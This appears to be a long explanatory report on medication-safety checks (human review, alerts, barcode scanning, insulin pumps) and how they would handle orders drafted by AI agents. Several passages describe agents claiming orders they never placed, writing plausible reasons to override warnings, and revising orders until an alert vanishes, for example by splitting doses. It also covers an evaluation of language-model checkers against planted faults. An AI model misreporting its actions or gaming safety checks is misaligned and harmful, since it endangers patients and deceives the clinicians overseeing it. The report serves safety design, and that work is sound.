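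On the other hand, a 1% error rate would be very good. At the 9.0% prescribing error rate in English hospitals, 600 items would contain 54 errors. The two rates may not be strictly comparable, but a hospital could be safer than before even if its reviewer missed two or three wrong orders a day. But the hospital shouldn't treat the reviewer's signature as proof that the orders are right.

Drafts also arrive unevenly. If 200 arrive in the hour after the morning ward round and the reviewer gets through 80 in that hour, the remaining 120 take another 90 minutes to clear, even if nothing new arrives. The draft for a patient with dangerously low potassium could be at the back of that queue unless the system sorts drafts by urgency.

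Adding a second reviewer would double the time available for each draft to 90 seconds. If that raised the catch rate from 60% to 80%, it would stop about 1.2 more wrong orders a day, and each additional one caught would require more than six hours of staff time. That might be worthwhile for insulin, but probably not for vitamin tablets.

### When AI makes reviewers better

In the Shanghai study, pharmacists working alone caught 55% of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions. With AI, they caught 98% in about half the time and were no more likely to reject good prescriptions.

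Most of the gain came from the AI, which flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions by itself. It also flagged 15 appropriate ones, and the pharmacists dismissed at least ten of those false alarms. Because the AI caught every error, the experiment couldn't show whether the pharmacists would have noticed one that it missed. The size of the gain is also uncertain because the experiment included only two pharmacists, both early in their careers.

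*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a Singapore study, found more mixed results. It tested pharmacists on 91 errors in 40 complex cases. The pharmacists identified 46% of the errors alone and 61% with an AI, although the differences between pharmacists alone, the AI alone and the two together were not statistically significant. With the AI, they caught 66% of the errors capable of serious harm, but their accuracy on dosing errors fell from 52% to 43%. The AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now old, and a better one would probably give fewer bad dosing suggestions. The drop still matters because it suggests that AI can improve a reviewer's average while making the reviewer worse at catching one important kind of error.

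In both studies, a person wrote the order and the AI helped someone else check it, so the AI could give the reviewer another reason to question the order. An agent's draft mostly gives the reviewer a reason to agree, so these gains may not carry over to reviewing AI-drafted orders.

### Can hospitals design a better review?

Clinicians could commit to a plan before they see the draft, an option mentioned earlier for high-alert medicines. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which asking people to decide before seeing an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial in which related techniques for making people stop and think, known as "cognitive forcing", did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. That trial did not study AI advice.

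Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's isn't enough by itself. The dermatologists did this and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the AI was wrong. The Kenyan clinicians had also written notes before asking for advice. The order also doesn't seem to determine whether AI helps overall. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Committing first mainly helps by exposing disagreements, such as 5 mg against 50 mg.

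Showing the source data can help or mislead. The dermatologists kept their own correct answer over the AI's wrong one in 8 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the AI, and in 23 of 25 when they saw no supporting citation. The citations might not have caused the whole difference, because doctors who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have judged its citations more favorably. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

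A sensible design would show the reviewer the facts that determine the dose, taken directly from the record: the latest kidney result and its date, the patient's weight, and their other medicines. The agent's written explanation of the dose is much less useful, because the reviewer has to check that too.

How clinicians correct a draft can also affect their effort and accuracy. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors use AI drafts to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the AI what to change took less effort than editing its draft directly, but it introduced errors. For a medication order, typing the right dose into the order is probably quick, and safer than asking the agent to rewrite it.

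Sampling, which Utah's pilots use in their later phases, saves a lot of time but stops few errors. In the 600-draft example, a reviewer who checked a random 10% before release would see 60 drafts a day and catch about one wrong order every three days, while more than five a day would go through. Sampling is much better for measuring the agent's error rate. With only 60 drafts to review, the reviewer could spend five minutes on each, finish in five hours, and get a more reliable estimate. Even then, it would take weeks to tell a 1% error rate from a 2% one.

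A hospital could instead measure its reviewers by planting six wrong drafts among each day's 600, which would add less than five minutes of work. After 22 working days it would have 132 tests, enough to estimate a catch rate of around 60% to within about eight percentage points. The tests might also keep reviewers more alert by making errors less rare, though this benefit is more speculative. They should include missing orders and drafts for the wrong patient as well as obvious overdoses, and a hard stop must prevent any planted order from reaching a patient. Local measurement is worthwhile because automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

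Limiting the queue is the simplest remedy. A hospital can set a maximum number of drafts per reviewer and have the agent stop drafting non-urgent orders when the queue is full. It can also have reviewers spend more time on riskier drafts. Suppose 60 of the 600 drafts are for high-alert medicines. If the reviewer spends three minutes on each of those and 30 seconds on each of the others, the total is still 7.5 hours. Each high-alert draft gets four times as much review time as before, and each of the others gets 15 seconds less.

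## Why are most medication alerts overridden, and can software check an agent?

A reviewer who has 45 seconds per draft needs help picking out the ones that need a three-minute review. Prescribing alerts are meant to provide that help, but prescribers dismiss most of them.

### How an alert works

The software compares each new order with a drug database and the patient's record. An interaction rule flags risky pairs of drugs, and a duplication rule flags a second order for the same or a similar medicine. An allergy rule compares the drug with the patient's recorded allergies. A dose rule checks the amount against a permitted range, sometimes adjusted for age, weight or kidney function.

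These rules often omit the fact that determines whether there is any danger. At a Rotterdam hospital, the interaction alert that doctors overrode most often was for ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, combined with diuretics (van der Sijs, 2009, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*). Blood pressure can fall sharply when a doctor adds an ACE inhibitor for a patient who already takes a diuretic, but the software raised the alert whichever drug came first.

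Allergy rules can be just as crude. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) analysed 101,492 allergy alerts from one year at an Alabama hospital. Only 9.7% were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest were for related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the alerts.

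### How often are doctors right to override?

That rate is extreme, but high override rates are normal. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range in 23 studies. In many of those studies, reviewers also checked patients' charts to judge whether the override was reasonable. The table gives the ranges across studies.

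| Alert type | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate medicine | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Doctors with alert fatigue can dismiss useful alerts about as often as useless ones. In one of these studies, by Nanji and colleagues, outpatient doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney alerts, but reviewers agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney ones.

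Prescribers who see more alerts also seem to override a larger share of them. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode an average of 70%. Alert fatigue could explain the difference, but the first group may also have treated more patients whose kidney disease they already knew about.

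Judgements of whether an override was appropriate are not very reliable, because each team wrote its own criteria, though reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other. Nanji and colleagues judged 12% of interaction alert overrides appropriate, while *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covers the same three years, judged 68% appropriate, even though it sampled the prescribers who overrode alerts most often.

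A doctor who overrides an alert may still have followed its advice. If the doctor orders the drug and then the blood test that the alert recommended, the software still counts an override. In Rotterdam, more than a third of the overridden interaction alerts called for a blood test. Few overrides lead to preventable harm. In the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, adverse events followed 2% to 6% of overrides. Only two of those studies assessed preventability, and overrides were judged to have led to preventable events in 0.8% of cases in one and in none in the other.

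### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 1% of orders are harmful, and that a rule is 90% sensitive (it flags 90% of harmful orders) and 90% specific (it stays silent on 90% of safe ones). Out of 10,000 orders:

- 100 are harmful, and the rule flags 90 of them
- 9,900 are safe, and the rule flags 990 of them
- 90 of the 1,080 alerts are true, or about 8%

A doctor who dismissed every alert would be right 92% of the time but would let through the 90 harmful orders the rule had caught.

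Making the rule more sensitive barely helps. Even if it caught all 100 harmful orders, only 9% of its alerts would be true. Raising its specificity to 99% would make nearly half of its alerts true, because false alarms would fall from 990 to 99. The rarity of harm matters just as much. At the English primary care rate of one potentially severe prescribing error per 2,900 items, only about one alert in 320 would be true. So if an agent renewed routine prescriptions, almost all the alerts it triggered would be false, even with a rule this accurate.

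Real figures can look similar. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that 10.5% of medication orders at one hospital triggered alerts, and reviewers judged 7.3% of a sample of 382 alerts clinically relevant. The similarity is partly coincidental, because the sample came from the drugs whose alerts doctors most often overrode.

### What has reduced alert fatigue?

When van der Sijs asked doctors and pharmacists about 24 frequently overridden alerts, few turned out to be safe to turn off throughout the hospital. That limits how many overrides a hospital can prevent by turning off alerts, even though just 20 interactions accounted for 76% of all interaction overrides in Rotterdam. Adding a seriousness level to each alert left doctors better informed, but they overrode more alerts than before.

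Using more of the patient's record is more promising. Masud and colleagues suggest that their hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts because the patient had taken the drug before. The lower figure is safer because it includes only patients who received the drug after staff had recorded the allergy. The higher figure also includes earlier doses, one of which may have caused the reaction. Even a later dose doesn't show that the drug caused no reaction.

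Machine learning can cut the number of alerts much further. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes an Israeli hospital where a system called MedAware generated close to 100 times fewer alerts than the old rules. The alerts were five times more clinically relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. If those multiples are per alert, as seems likely, the new system raised about one-twentieth as many relevant alerts in total. Some of the missing alerts were probably repeats, but a hospital should check this before turning off the old rules. In a Boston study, the existing software would not have raised 68% of MedAware's alerts, which is a good reason to use both.

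Hospitals can also vary how strongly an alert interrupts. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 flagged prescriptions at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital. Reminders, which doctors could ignore, stopped 1% of the prescriptions they flagged. Warnings that required a revision or a written reason stopped 54%, and mandatory alerts stopped 97%. The hospital chose which problems got which level, so the level may not explain the whole difference. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that the studies showing such methods are feasible each took place at a single site.

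### The hard stop that worked too well

If doctors dismiss ordinary alerts, a hospital might prefer one that they can't dismiss. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of such an alert at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert concerned warfarin, an anticoagulant, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients on warfarin.

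The researchers assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. In one group, the software blocked any order that would combine the drugs. The clinician could bypass the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, as was normal practice. The researchers counted a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

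Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of the 194 hard stops. In the other group, they gave it up in 13.5% of the 148 cases where a hard stop would have appeared. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

The hard stop also delayed or prevented treatment that four patients needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The 194 alerts involved 52 patients, so about one in 13 was affected. Nobody found an infection or clot caused by the delays, but the ethics board stopped the trial early. Before the trial, the same board had been confident enough in the alert to question whether it was ethical to have a group without it.

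The trial didn't show whether the block did more good than harm, because the researchers had not yet compared bleeding between the groups. Strom told HCPLive, in *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, that hospitals should use such alerts "extremely judiciously", for cases with no acceptable alternative. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

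### When the prescriber is an agent

An agent can process its six-hundredth alert of the day as thoroughly as its first. A hospital could therefore give an agent many more alerts than a doctor could tolerate, and have it look up the missing facts. For the ACE inhibitor alert, the agent could check which drug came first.

But an agent can also justify ignoring a warning. In Alabama, the most common reason for overriding an allergy alert was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", and doctors there said informally that they often picked a meaningless reason. A language model can write a fluent, specific reason every time, which makes a bad override harder to spot. Ghafouri found a related failure among language models that judged an agent's work. In 9 of 40 explanations for a "safe" verdict, the model acknowledged that a reported value contradicted the patient's record but passed the work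 anyway.

A written reason therefore shouldn't be enough to release an agent's order. If the agent's reason is that staff will monitor the patient's potassium, the software can check that someone has ordered the blood test. This check matters because agents sometimes claim to have placed orders they never submitted.

The Shanghai system shows how a weak release rule could fail. If a doctor gave a reason for overriding a warning and a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist had 30 seconds to respond before the software issued the prescription. The 30 seconds ran out in 295 of 1,384 reviews. An agent can supply reasons far faster than a pharmacist can read them, so its order should stay on hold if the pharmacist doesn't respond.

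The opposite failure is an agent that escalates every alert. With 600 drafts a day and the rule from the calculation above, clinicians would receive about 65 escalations, five of them true. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take more than three hours. On the Rotterdam wards, 34% of orders triggered an alert. At that rate, there would be about 200 escalations and ten hours of work. Clinicians would soon develop alert fatigue again and start dismissing the escalations.

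Letting the agent fix simple problems, such as a duplicate order, would shorten that queue. But an agent that keeps revising an order until the alert disappears may find a version that no rule covers, for example by splitting one large dose into two smaller orders. The software should limit the agent's attempts and check the combined dose. A hard stop also needs a clinician who will take over promptly, or the agent's patients could face the same delays as the patients in Philadelphia.

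### Planting faults in an agent's work

A second program could check the agent's orders before a clinician sees them. To test this, Ghafouri took 193 correct runs on MedAgentBench's test EHR and made 416 copies with one planted error each. In some copies, an order went to another patient or the dose was ten times too high. In others, the order was missing but the agent's final answer still listed it as placed.

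Six open-weight language models then judged the correct and faulty versions separately. The main score was how much more often a model flagged the faulty version than the correct one, so a model that flagged everything would score zero. When the models saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs and couldn't tell the two versions apart. When they also saw the agent's actions and the EHR's responses, they flagged about 7% of correct runs and caught most of the faults.

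The table compares the models with a fixed program that checked such things as patient identity, required blood tests and doses. Here the models saw the whole run.

| Planted fault | Caught by fixed rules | Caught by one model, on average | Caught by most of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 99% | 100% |
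| Order contradicts the blood result | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Blood test lookup skipped | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Blood result or other value misreported | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Order claimed but never placed | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All faults | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The rules and a majority of the models together caught 97% of the faults. Combining them helped because they missed different faults. The rules missed every wrong code and most wrong units, but the models caught nearly all of these. Together, the two methods caught every fault except some misreported values, so any fault that got past both must have been of that type. An agent might tell a doctor that a patient's potassium is normal when the record shows that it is low. Missing such an error is serious if the doctor relies on the agent's summary.

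The 97% somewhat overstates how well the combination performs. Correct runs had to pass the fixed rules to enter the study, so the rules could not raise a false alarm on any of them. The study therefore can't show how many false alarms the combination would produce. The faults were also artificial and came one at a time, and only 18 were wrong dose sizes.

If 1% of runs contained a fault, about 25% of warnings from the best single model would be true. That is three times the share for the rule in the earlier calculation, but a clinician would still investigate about three false alarms for every real fault.

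A model adapted for medicine isn't necessarily better at catching dosing errors. MedGemma, the medical version of Google's Gemma model, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses in the study, while the general-purpose version missed none.

### Can language models find prescribing errors?

Checking a person's prescription is a slightly different task, because the model has to judge the treatment as well as the agent's steps. In the Shanghai pharmacists' study described earlier, the language model caught every inappropriate prescription and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others. But 29% of the prescriptions in that sample were inappropriate. Liu and colleagues calculate that if only 5% were, about 35% of the model's alerts would be correct. At 1%, about 9% would be correct, barely better than the rule with 90% sensitivity, even though the model missed no inappropriate prescriptions.

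The sample also contained no confirmed drug interactions or contraindications, so the study can't show whether the model would have caught them. The model had no access to patients' allergies, kidney function or earlier medicines, which many of the most useful alerts depend on.

The researchers used each drug's code to find its official package insert and added the relevant text to the model's instructions. This reduced the share of prescriptions for which the model made a false statement from 19.7% to 4.7%. Most of the remaining false statements were about drug interactions. If the software couldn't find a drug's insert, it sent the prescription to a pharmacist instead of the model.

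Ong and colleagues had less success in Singapore, where giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet extra reference material reduced its accuracy from 51% to 49%. Their software searched documents for relevant passages, which is less exact than looking up a drug by its code, and their cases were much harder, with a median of 13 medication orders each. Without the extra material, about two-thirds of the model's reports of problems were wrong. Working alone, it caught 52% of the errors that could cause serious harm, fewer than pharmacists caught with its help. Newer models should do better than those in either study, but a hospital would need to test them on its own patients.

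### A checker with the same blind spots

A second check, whether by a nurse or by software, helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. If an agent prescribes metformin because it can't see a recent kidney result, a checker that reads the same incomplete record will approve the order too, however intelligent it is. The checker should therefore have its own connection to the laboratory system and hold the order when a required result is missing.

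A checker built on the agent's own model may also share its errors. If the model has learned a wrong dose for a rare drug, it will probably accept that dose when checking an order. After accounting for the types of fault, Ghafouri found no sign that models favoured agents from their own family. This is only mildly reassuring, because the faults came from the researcher's software and weren't mistakes that the models themselves tend to make.

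Combining different models helped only a little, because they tended to miss the same faults. The six models together scored 0.85 at telling faulty runs from correct ones, compared with 0.81 for the best one alone. The agent's reasoning can also mislead a checker. When the models could read it, their score on misreported values fell by 0.18. A checker should therefore get the order and the original record, but not the agent's reasoning.

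### Fixed rules or a language model?

Fixed rules give the same answer every time, and a pharmacist can read them to see why they blocked an order. Language models are less consistent. When Ghafouri repeated a sample of the judgements, the models gave the same verdict 93.4% of the time. Rules are therefore better for blocking doses that no patient should receive and for limiting what an agent may order.

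But software catches only the errors its rules cover. In April 2024, pharmacists at the Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital revised the dose rule for a children's nasal spray. The software had been flagging two to four prescriptions a month for the wrong dose, and in May it flagged 3,022. Doctors did not issue most of the flagged prescriptions, which suggests that the old rule had been missing a very common problem. Nothing on the screen would have revealed this, because no alert appears when an order is safe or when the rules miss an error.

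Language models are better suited to problems that are hard to write as rules, such as a drug that doesn't match the reason for treatment in a doctor's note. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes a system that keeps drug facts in a structured database and has a language model check a prescription against them step by step, so a pharmacist can trace a warning to a specific fact. The check can still fail if the database is wrong or the model applies the wrong fact to the patient.

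A short list of well-tested rules can block an agent's order outright. A language model's warning is more often wrong, so it should instead send the order to a clinician, along with the conflicting value from the record. The hospital should also have pharmacists examine a random sample of the orders that neither the rules nor the model flagged, since those are the only orders that would expose a missing rule or a type of error that both miss.

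## What do barcode checks stop, and what do they let through?

Alerts and checking programs examine an order before anyone acts on it. Staff scan barcodes later, when they supply the medicine and give it to the patient. There is better evidence that barcode scanning prevents errors than that second-person checks do, but most of the errors it prevents arise after the prescriber has finished the order.

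### Scan by scan

Suppose a doctor orders one 5 mg blood pressure tablet each morning for a patient on a ward. The order creates an entry in the electronic administration record, which lists every dose the patient is due. In the pharmacy, a technician or robot picks the tablet and scans its packaging, and the software checks that the product matches the order. Many wards keep common medicines in a cabinet instead, and staff scan the packages when they restock it.

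At 8 a.m. the nurse scans the patient's wristband, which opens that patient's list of doses, and then scans the tablet's packaging. The software checks whether the patient has an active order for that product at about that time. If so, the nurse gives the tablet and the software records the product, dose and time. If not, perhaps because the tablet is meant for the patient in the next bed, the software shows a warning.

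Barcode scans check the product, the patient and the time against the order, but they don't check the order against the patient's weight, kidney function or diagnosis. A matching scan therefore shows that the medicine is the one ordered, but the order itself may be wrong. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* accordingly places the benefit of barcode systems at the bedside rather than at earlier steps.

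Barcode scanning is suited to catching the kind of error that led to a death described by AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality. A doctor correctly ordered 800 mg of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, but a nurse misread the order as 8,000 mg. The nurse collected 32 vials from three dispensing machines, when four were enough, and the patient died minutes after the infusion. Software that counted scanned vials against the order could have warned the nurse at the fifth vial. It couldn't have measured how much the nurse drew from each vial, because a barcode identifies only a product and its strength.

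The share of US hospitals using bedside scanning rose from 1.5% in 2002 to 92.6% in 2016, according to *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice*. Scanning to verify what the pharmacy dispenses was less common, at 61.9% of hospitals in 2017.

### How many errors does scanning prevent?

The best-known evaluation is *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon and colleagues, 2010). Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses at a US academic medical centre, on units with and without scanning and an electronic administration record. Franklin and colleagues (2007) ran a smaller before-and-after study of a system that combined electronic prescribing, automated drug storage and barcoded wristbands on a surgical ward in a London teaching hospital.

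| Study | Measure | Without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poon | Doses with an error other than timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Poon | Doses with such an error that could cause harm | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Poon | Errors in copying out orders | 6.1% | 0% |
| Franklin | Doses with an error (not intravenous) | 7.0% | 4.3% |
| Franklin | Doses given without an identity check | 82.6% | 18.9% |
| Franklin | Orders with a prescribing error | 3.8% | 2.0% |

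Administration errors fell by about 40% in both studies. In Poon and colleagues' Boston study, that meant one fewer error for every 21 doses. Neither study randomised wards, so other changes may explain some of the improvement.

Barcode scanning didn't cause every change in the table. Copying errors disappeared in Boston because orders went straight into the administration record, so nobody had to copy them. Prescribing errors in London presumably fell because of the prescribing software, since scanning doesn't check a doctor's choice of drug. That software also increased the time needed to prescribe a regular medicine from 15 seconds to 39.

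Poon and colleagues counted an administration error when the dose given differed from the doctor's order. By that measure, a nurse who gave a tenfold overdose as ordered made no error, so scanning could eliminate administration errors without making that patient any safer.

Later work mostly supports the earlier results. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, a plan for a new evaluation, cites four systematic reviews that suggest scanning reduces wrong doses, medicines, patients and routes but has little effect on timing errors. Results vary considerably between studies, possibly because hospitals install and use the systems differently. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020) compared two similar British surgical wards, one with scanning and one without. Nurses checked patients'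 identities more often on the ward with scanning, and drug rounds took about as long on both.

*Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* reports that dispensing errors fell from 0.0063% to 0.0035% after barcoding in the pharmacy system with the very low recorded error rate. That is a 44% reduction, but only about one fewer recorded error per 36,000 orders. Wrong-drug errors fell by 57%, which makes sense because scanners are best at identifying the drug.

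*Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* reports that pharmacists at a children's hospital said scanning saved time by replacing a colleague's check that they had the correct medicine. Scanning seems a reasonable substitute for that check, but it would be a bad way to check the calculation of a child's dose, because the scanner doesn't test whether the ordered dose is correct.

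### Scanning the cart instead of the patient

Nurses sometimes scan barcodes in ways that keep the check from catching errors. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* cites Koppel and colleagues (2008), who identified 15 types of workaround and 31 causes. Some nurses attached copies of patients' identification barcodes to computer carts. Others scanned several patients' medicines in advance and carried them together on one cart. Either workaround lets a nurse give medicines to the wrong patient while the record shows a match.

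Many of the causes were practical: torn or missing barcodes on medicines, soaked or chewed wristbands, flat batteries, patchy wireless coverage and emergencies. Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues (2025) found much the same problems in their review of later research, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*. Telling nurses to comply won't fix these problems, and when a patient needs the medicine immediately, a workaround may be safer.

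Working around barcode checks seems to make medication errors more likely. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* describes how observers watched nurses in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016 without telling them the true aim of the observation. Van der Veen and colleagues (2018) found that doses given with a workaround had about three times the odds of an error. A hectic shift could cause both the workaround and the error, so workarounds may not account for the whole difference.

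### The UCSF overdose

In 2013 a barcode scan worked as designed and helped an overdose reach a patient. A 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease was at a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. He regularly took Septra, a combination of the antibiotics trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole. He should have had one tablet that evening, but he swallowed 38½, which many accounts round to 39.

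The error began when a pharmacist asked the resident doctor to correct the original entry to a dose of 160 mg, according to Salber's *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine’s computer age* (2015). The resident typed 160, meaning the total dose in milligrams. But the ordering screen defaulted to the last unit used, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the order became 160 mg for every kilogram.

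A double-strength tablet contains 160 mg of trimethoprim, according to UCSF's dosing guide, so the size of the overdose is easy to reconstruct:

- 38.5 tablets × 160 mg = 6,160 mg
- 6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per kilogram = 38.5 kg, roughly the boy's weight

The wrong unit had multiplied the dose by his weight in kilograms. For a 70 kg adult, the same error would have produced an order for 70 tablets.

The order then went through five checks.

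| Check | What it tested | Why the order passed |
|---|---|---|
| Dose alert | The amount against a permitted range | The alert appeared, and the resident overrode it |
| Pharmacist | Whether the order was suitable to dispense | The order came back signed after a correction, and the pharmacist also passed over the alerts |
| Dispensing robot | Which product to pack, and how many | The robot packed what the order specified |
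| Nurse | Whether the dose seemed reasonable | The nurse was suspicious, but accepted the scan's confirmation |
| Barcode scan | The medicine and patient against the order | The order really did specify that medicine, for that patient, in that amount |

The dose alert was the only automatic check that could have caught the error. It flagged the excessive dose each time, but each time a person decided to keep the dose, *The Hospitalist* reports. ALiEM, an emergency medicine education site, suggests that the resident had probably seen so many needless alerts that this one looked like another. The investigation also blamed an overly complex ordering program and a busy satellite pharmacy where staff were easily distracted, according to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015).

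A robot counted out the 38½ tablets. A person doing the counting might have asked why there were so many, as EyeWorld (2017) notes. The nurse was working on an unfamiliar ward and had previously given this antibiotic only as a liquid or into a vein, so the number of tablets was harder to judge.

The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) describes a nurse who thought a boy's dose seemed large. The nurse considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and then scanned the first tablet. The screen confirmed the dose. The nurse wondered whether the boy was in a research programme and gave him the tablets. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so he had little reason to object.

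The nurse doubted the number but was reassured when the scan showed the same one. Without a scanner, the nurse might have phoned somebody, though a busy nurse might just as easily have trusted a printed order.

The boy later became anxious and mildly confused and said he felt numb all over. He had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP Canada Automation Bias and Automation Complacency* (2016) describes a similar case. A nurse gave a high dose of insulin after a check indicated the correct patient, medicine and dose. Afterwards, an "uneasy feeling" led the nurse to look at the patient's records, which listed a usual dose of 10 units. The nurse gave glucose in time to prevent serious harm.

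CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a patient who was transferred to a rehabilitation unit and whose dose of digoxin, a heart drug, was already wrong. A doctor accurately converted that dose into micrograms, so the order was for 625 micrograms instead of about 62. A pharmacist overrode a maximum-dose warning without phoning the doctor, a nurse copied the order into the administration record, and the patient received ten times the intended dose. Neither the conversion nor the copying exposed the error, because both accurately reproduced the wrong dose.

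Robert Wachter, the UCSF doctor who wrote a book about the Septra overdose, still told AHRQ that a hospital without barcoding would be one to avoid. His view is consistent with the evaluations, in which nurses would have made many more errors without scanners.

### When an agent writes the order

An agent that writes orders would do the resident's job in the UCSF case, entering the order before it reaches the robot and the scanner. If the agent chose the wrong unit, the robot would dispense the wrong dose and the scanner would confirm that it matched the order. A robot that counts tablets from the dose field would also dispense the wrong amount if an agent entered a wrong number there, as MIRA sometimes did.

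An order in the wrong patient's chart would pass too. Suppose an agent handles two patients called Garcia and orders insulin for the wrong one. The pharmacy sends the insulin for that patient, and the nurse scans that patient's wristband. The drug and the wristband both match the order, so the scan raises no warning. It would raise one if the order were in the right chart but the nurse went to the wrong bed.

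In the English estimates, hospital prescribers make roughly one potentially severe error per 150 items, and nurses make roughly one per 1,800 doses. If scanning halved the nurses' errors, as it did the potentially harmful ones in Boston, their rate would fall to roughly one per 3,600. The prescribing rate would stay at roughly one per 150 unless a pharmacist or an alert caught more of those errors.

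A wrong order can also affect many doses, while a bedside slip usually affects one. If an agent orders twice the right amount of an antibiotic three times a day for five days, nurses will give 15 wrong doses, and the administration record will show 15 successful barcode matches. A hospital evaluating an agent therefore shouldn't treat a lack of scan warnings as evidence that the agent's orders were right.

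Dispensing software could check orders against an independent limit. For example, it could hold any single dose of more than ten tablets until a pharmacist has phoned the ward. This would delay a few legitimate doses, but it would have stopped the Septra dose without relying on anyone to read an alert. The software should also show staff the final quantity, because "38½ tablets" looks much stranger than "160 mg/kg".

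The UCSF order also shows why a corrected draft needs a full review. A pharmacist who has just asked for a change expects to see it made, and can easily miss a new error that the change introduced. If an agent revises an order after a query, someone should check the whole order again, including the fields that nobody asked the agent to change.

### Medicines taken at home

Outpatients take their medicines at home without a barcode scan. A community pharmacy can check that the bottle matches the prescription, but the last person able to notice a wrong dose is usually the patient or a relative.

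Sometimes a parent notices the error. In AHRQ's *Weighty mistake*, a mother phoned to report that staff had entered the wrong weight for her child, an error that led to a twofold overdose. If she had asked only for a different antibiotic, the new prescription would probably have contained the same error. The pharmacy would probably have received the same wrong weight electronically, so its dose check would have been little help.

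A wrong renewal is even harder for the patient to notice. If an AI renews a tablet that a hospital doctor stopped last week, the patient receives the usual drug at the usual dose with the usual label.

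## Where have programs already been trusted to change doses?

Software already chooses doses for some patients at home. People with type 1 diabetes can wear an insulin pump that a program adjusts every few minutes, and no clinician or pharmacist looks at the individual changes. Insulin is a high-alert medicine, so letting a program adjust it is bolder than letting one renew tablets in Utah, but the evidence behind it is much stronger.

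### How an insulin pump chooses a dose

The Omnipod 5 is a good example. Its FDA clearance file, which Innolitics reproduces, describes a loop:

1. A glucose sensor worn by the patient sends a reading to the pump.
2. The program predicts where the patient's glucose is heading.
3. It compares this with a target, which the user can set between 110 and 150 mg/dL, and increases, decreases or pauses the insulin.
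4. Five minutes later, it calculates again.
5. If the pump gets no sensor data for 20 minutes, it delivers no more than a background ("basal") rate programmed in advance. Full automation resumes when a valid reading arrives.

The program makes 288 of these decisions a day, so a slightly excessive dose does little damage. When glucose starts to fall, the sensor detects it and the program cuts the insulin. This only works if the sensor is accurate, because one that reads too high would push every decision toward too much insulin.

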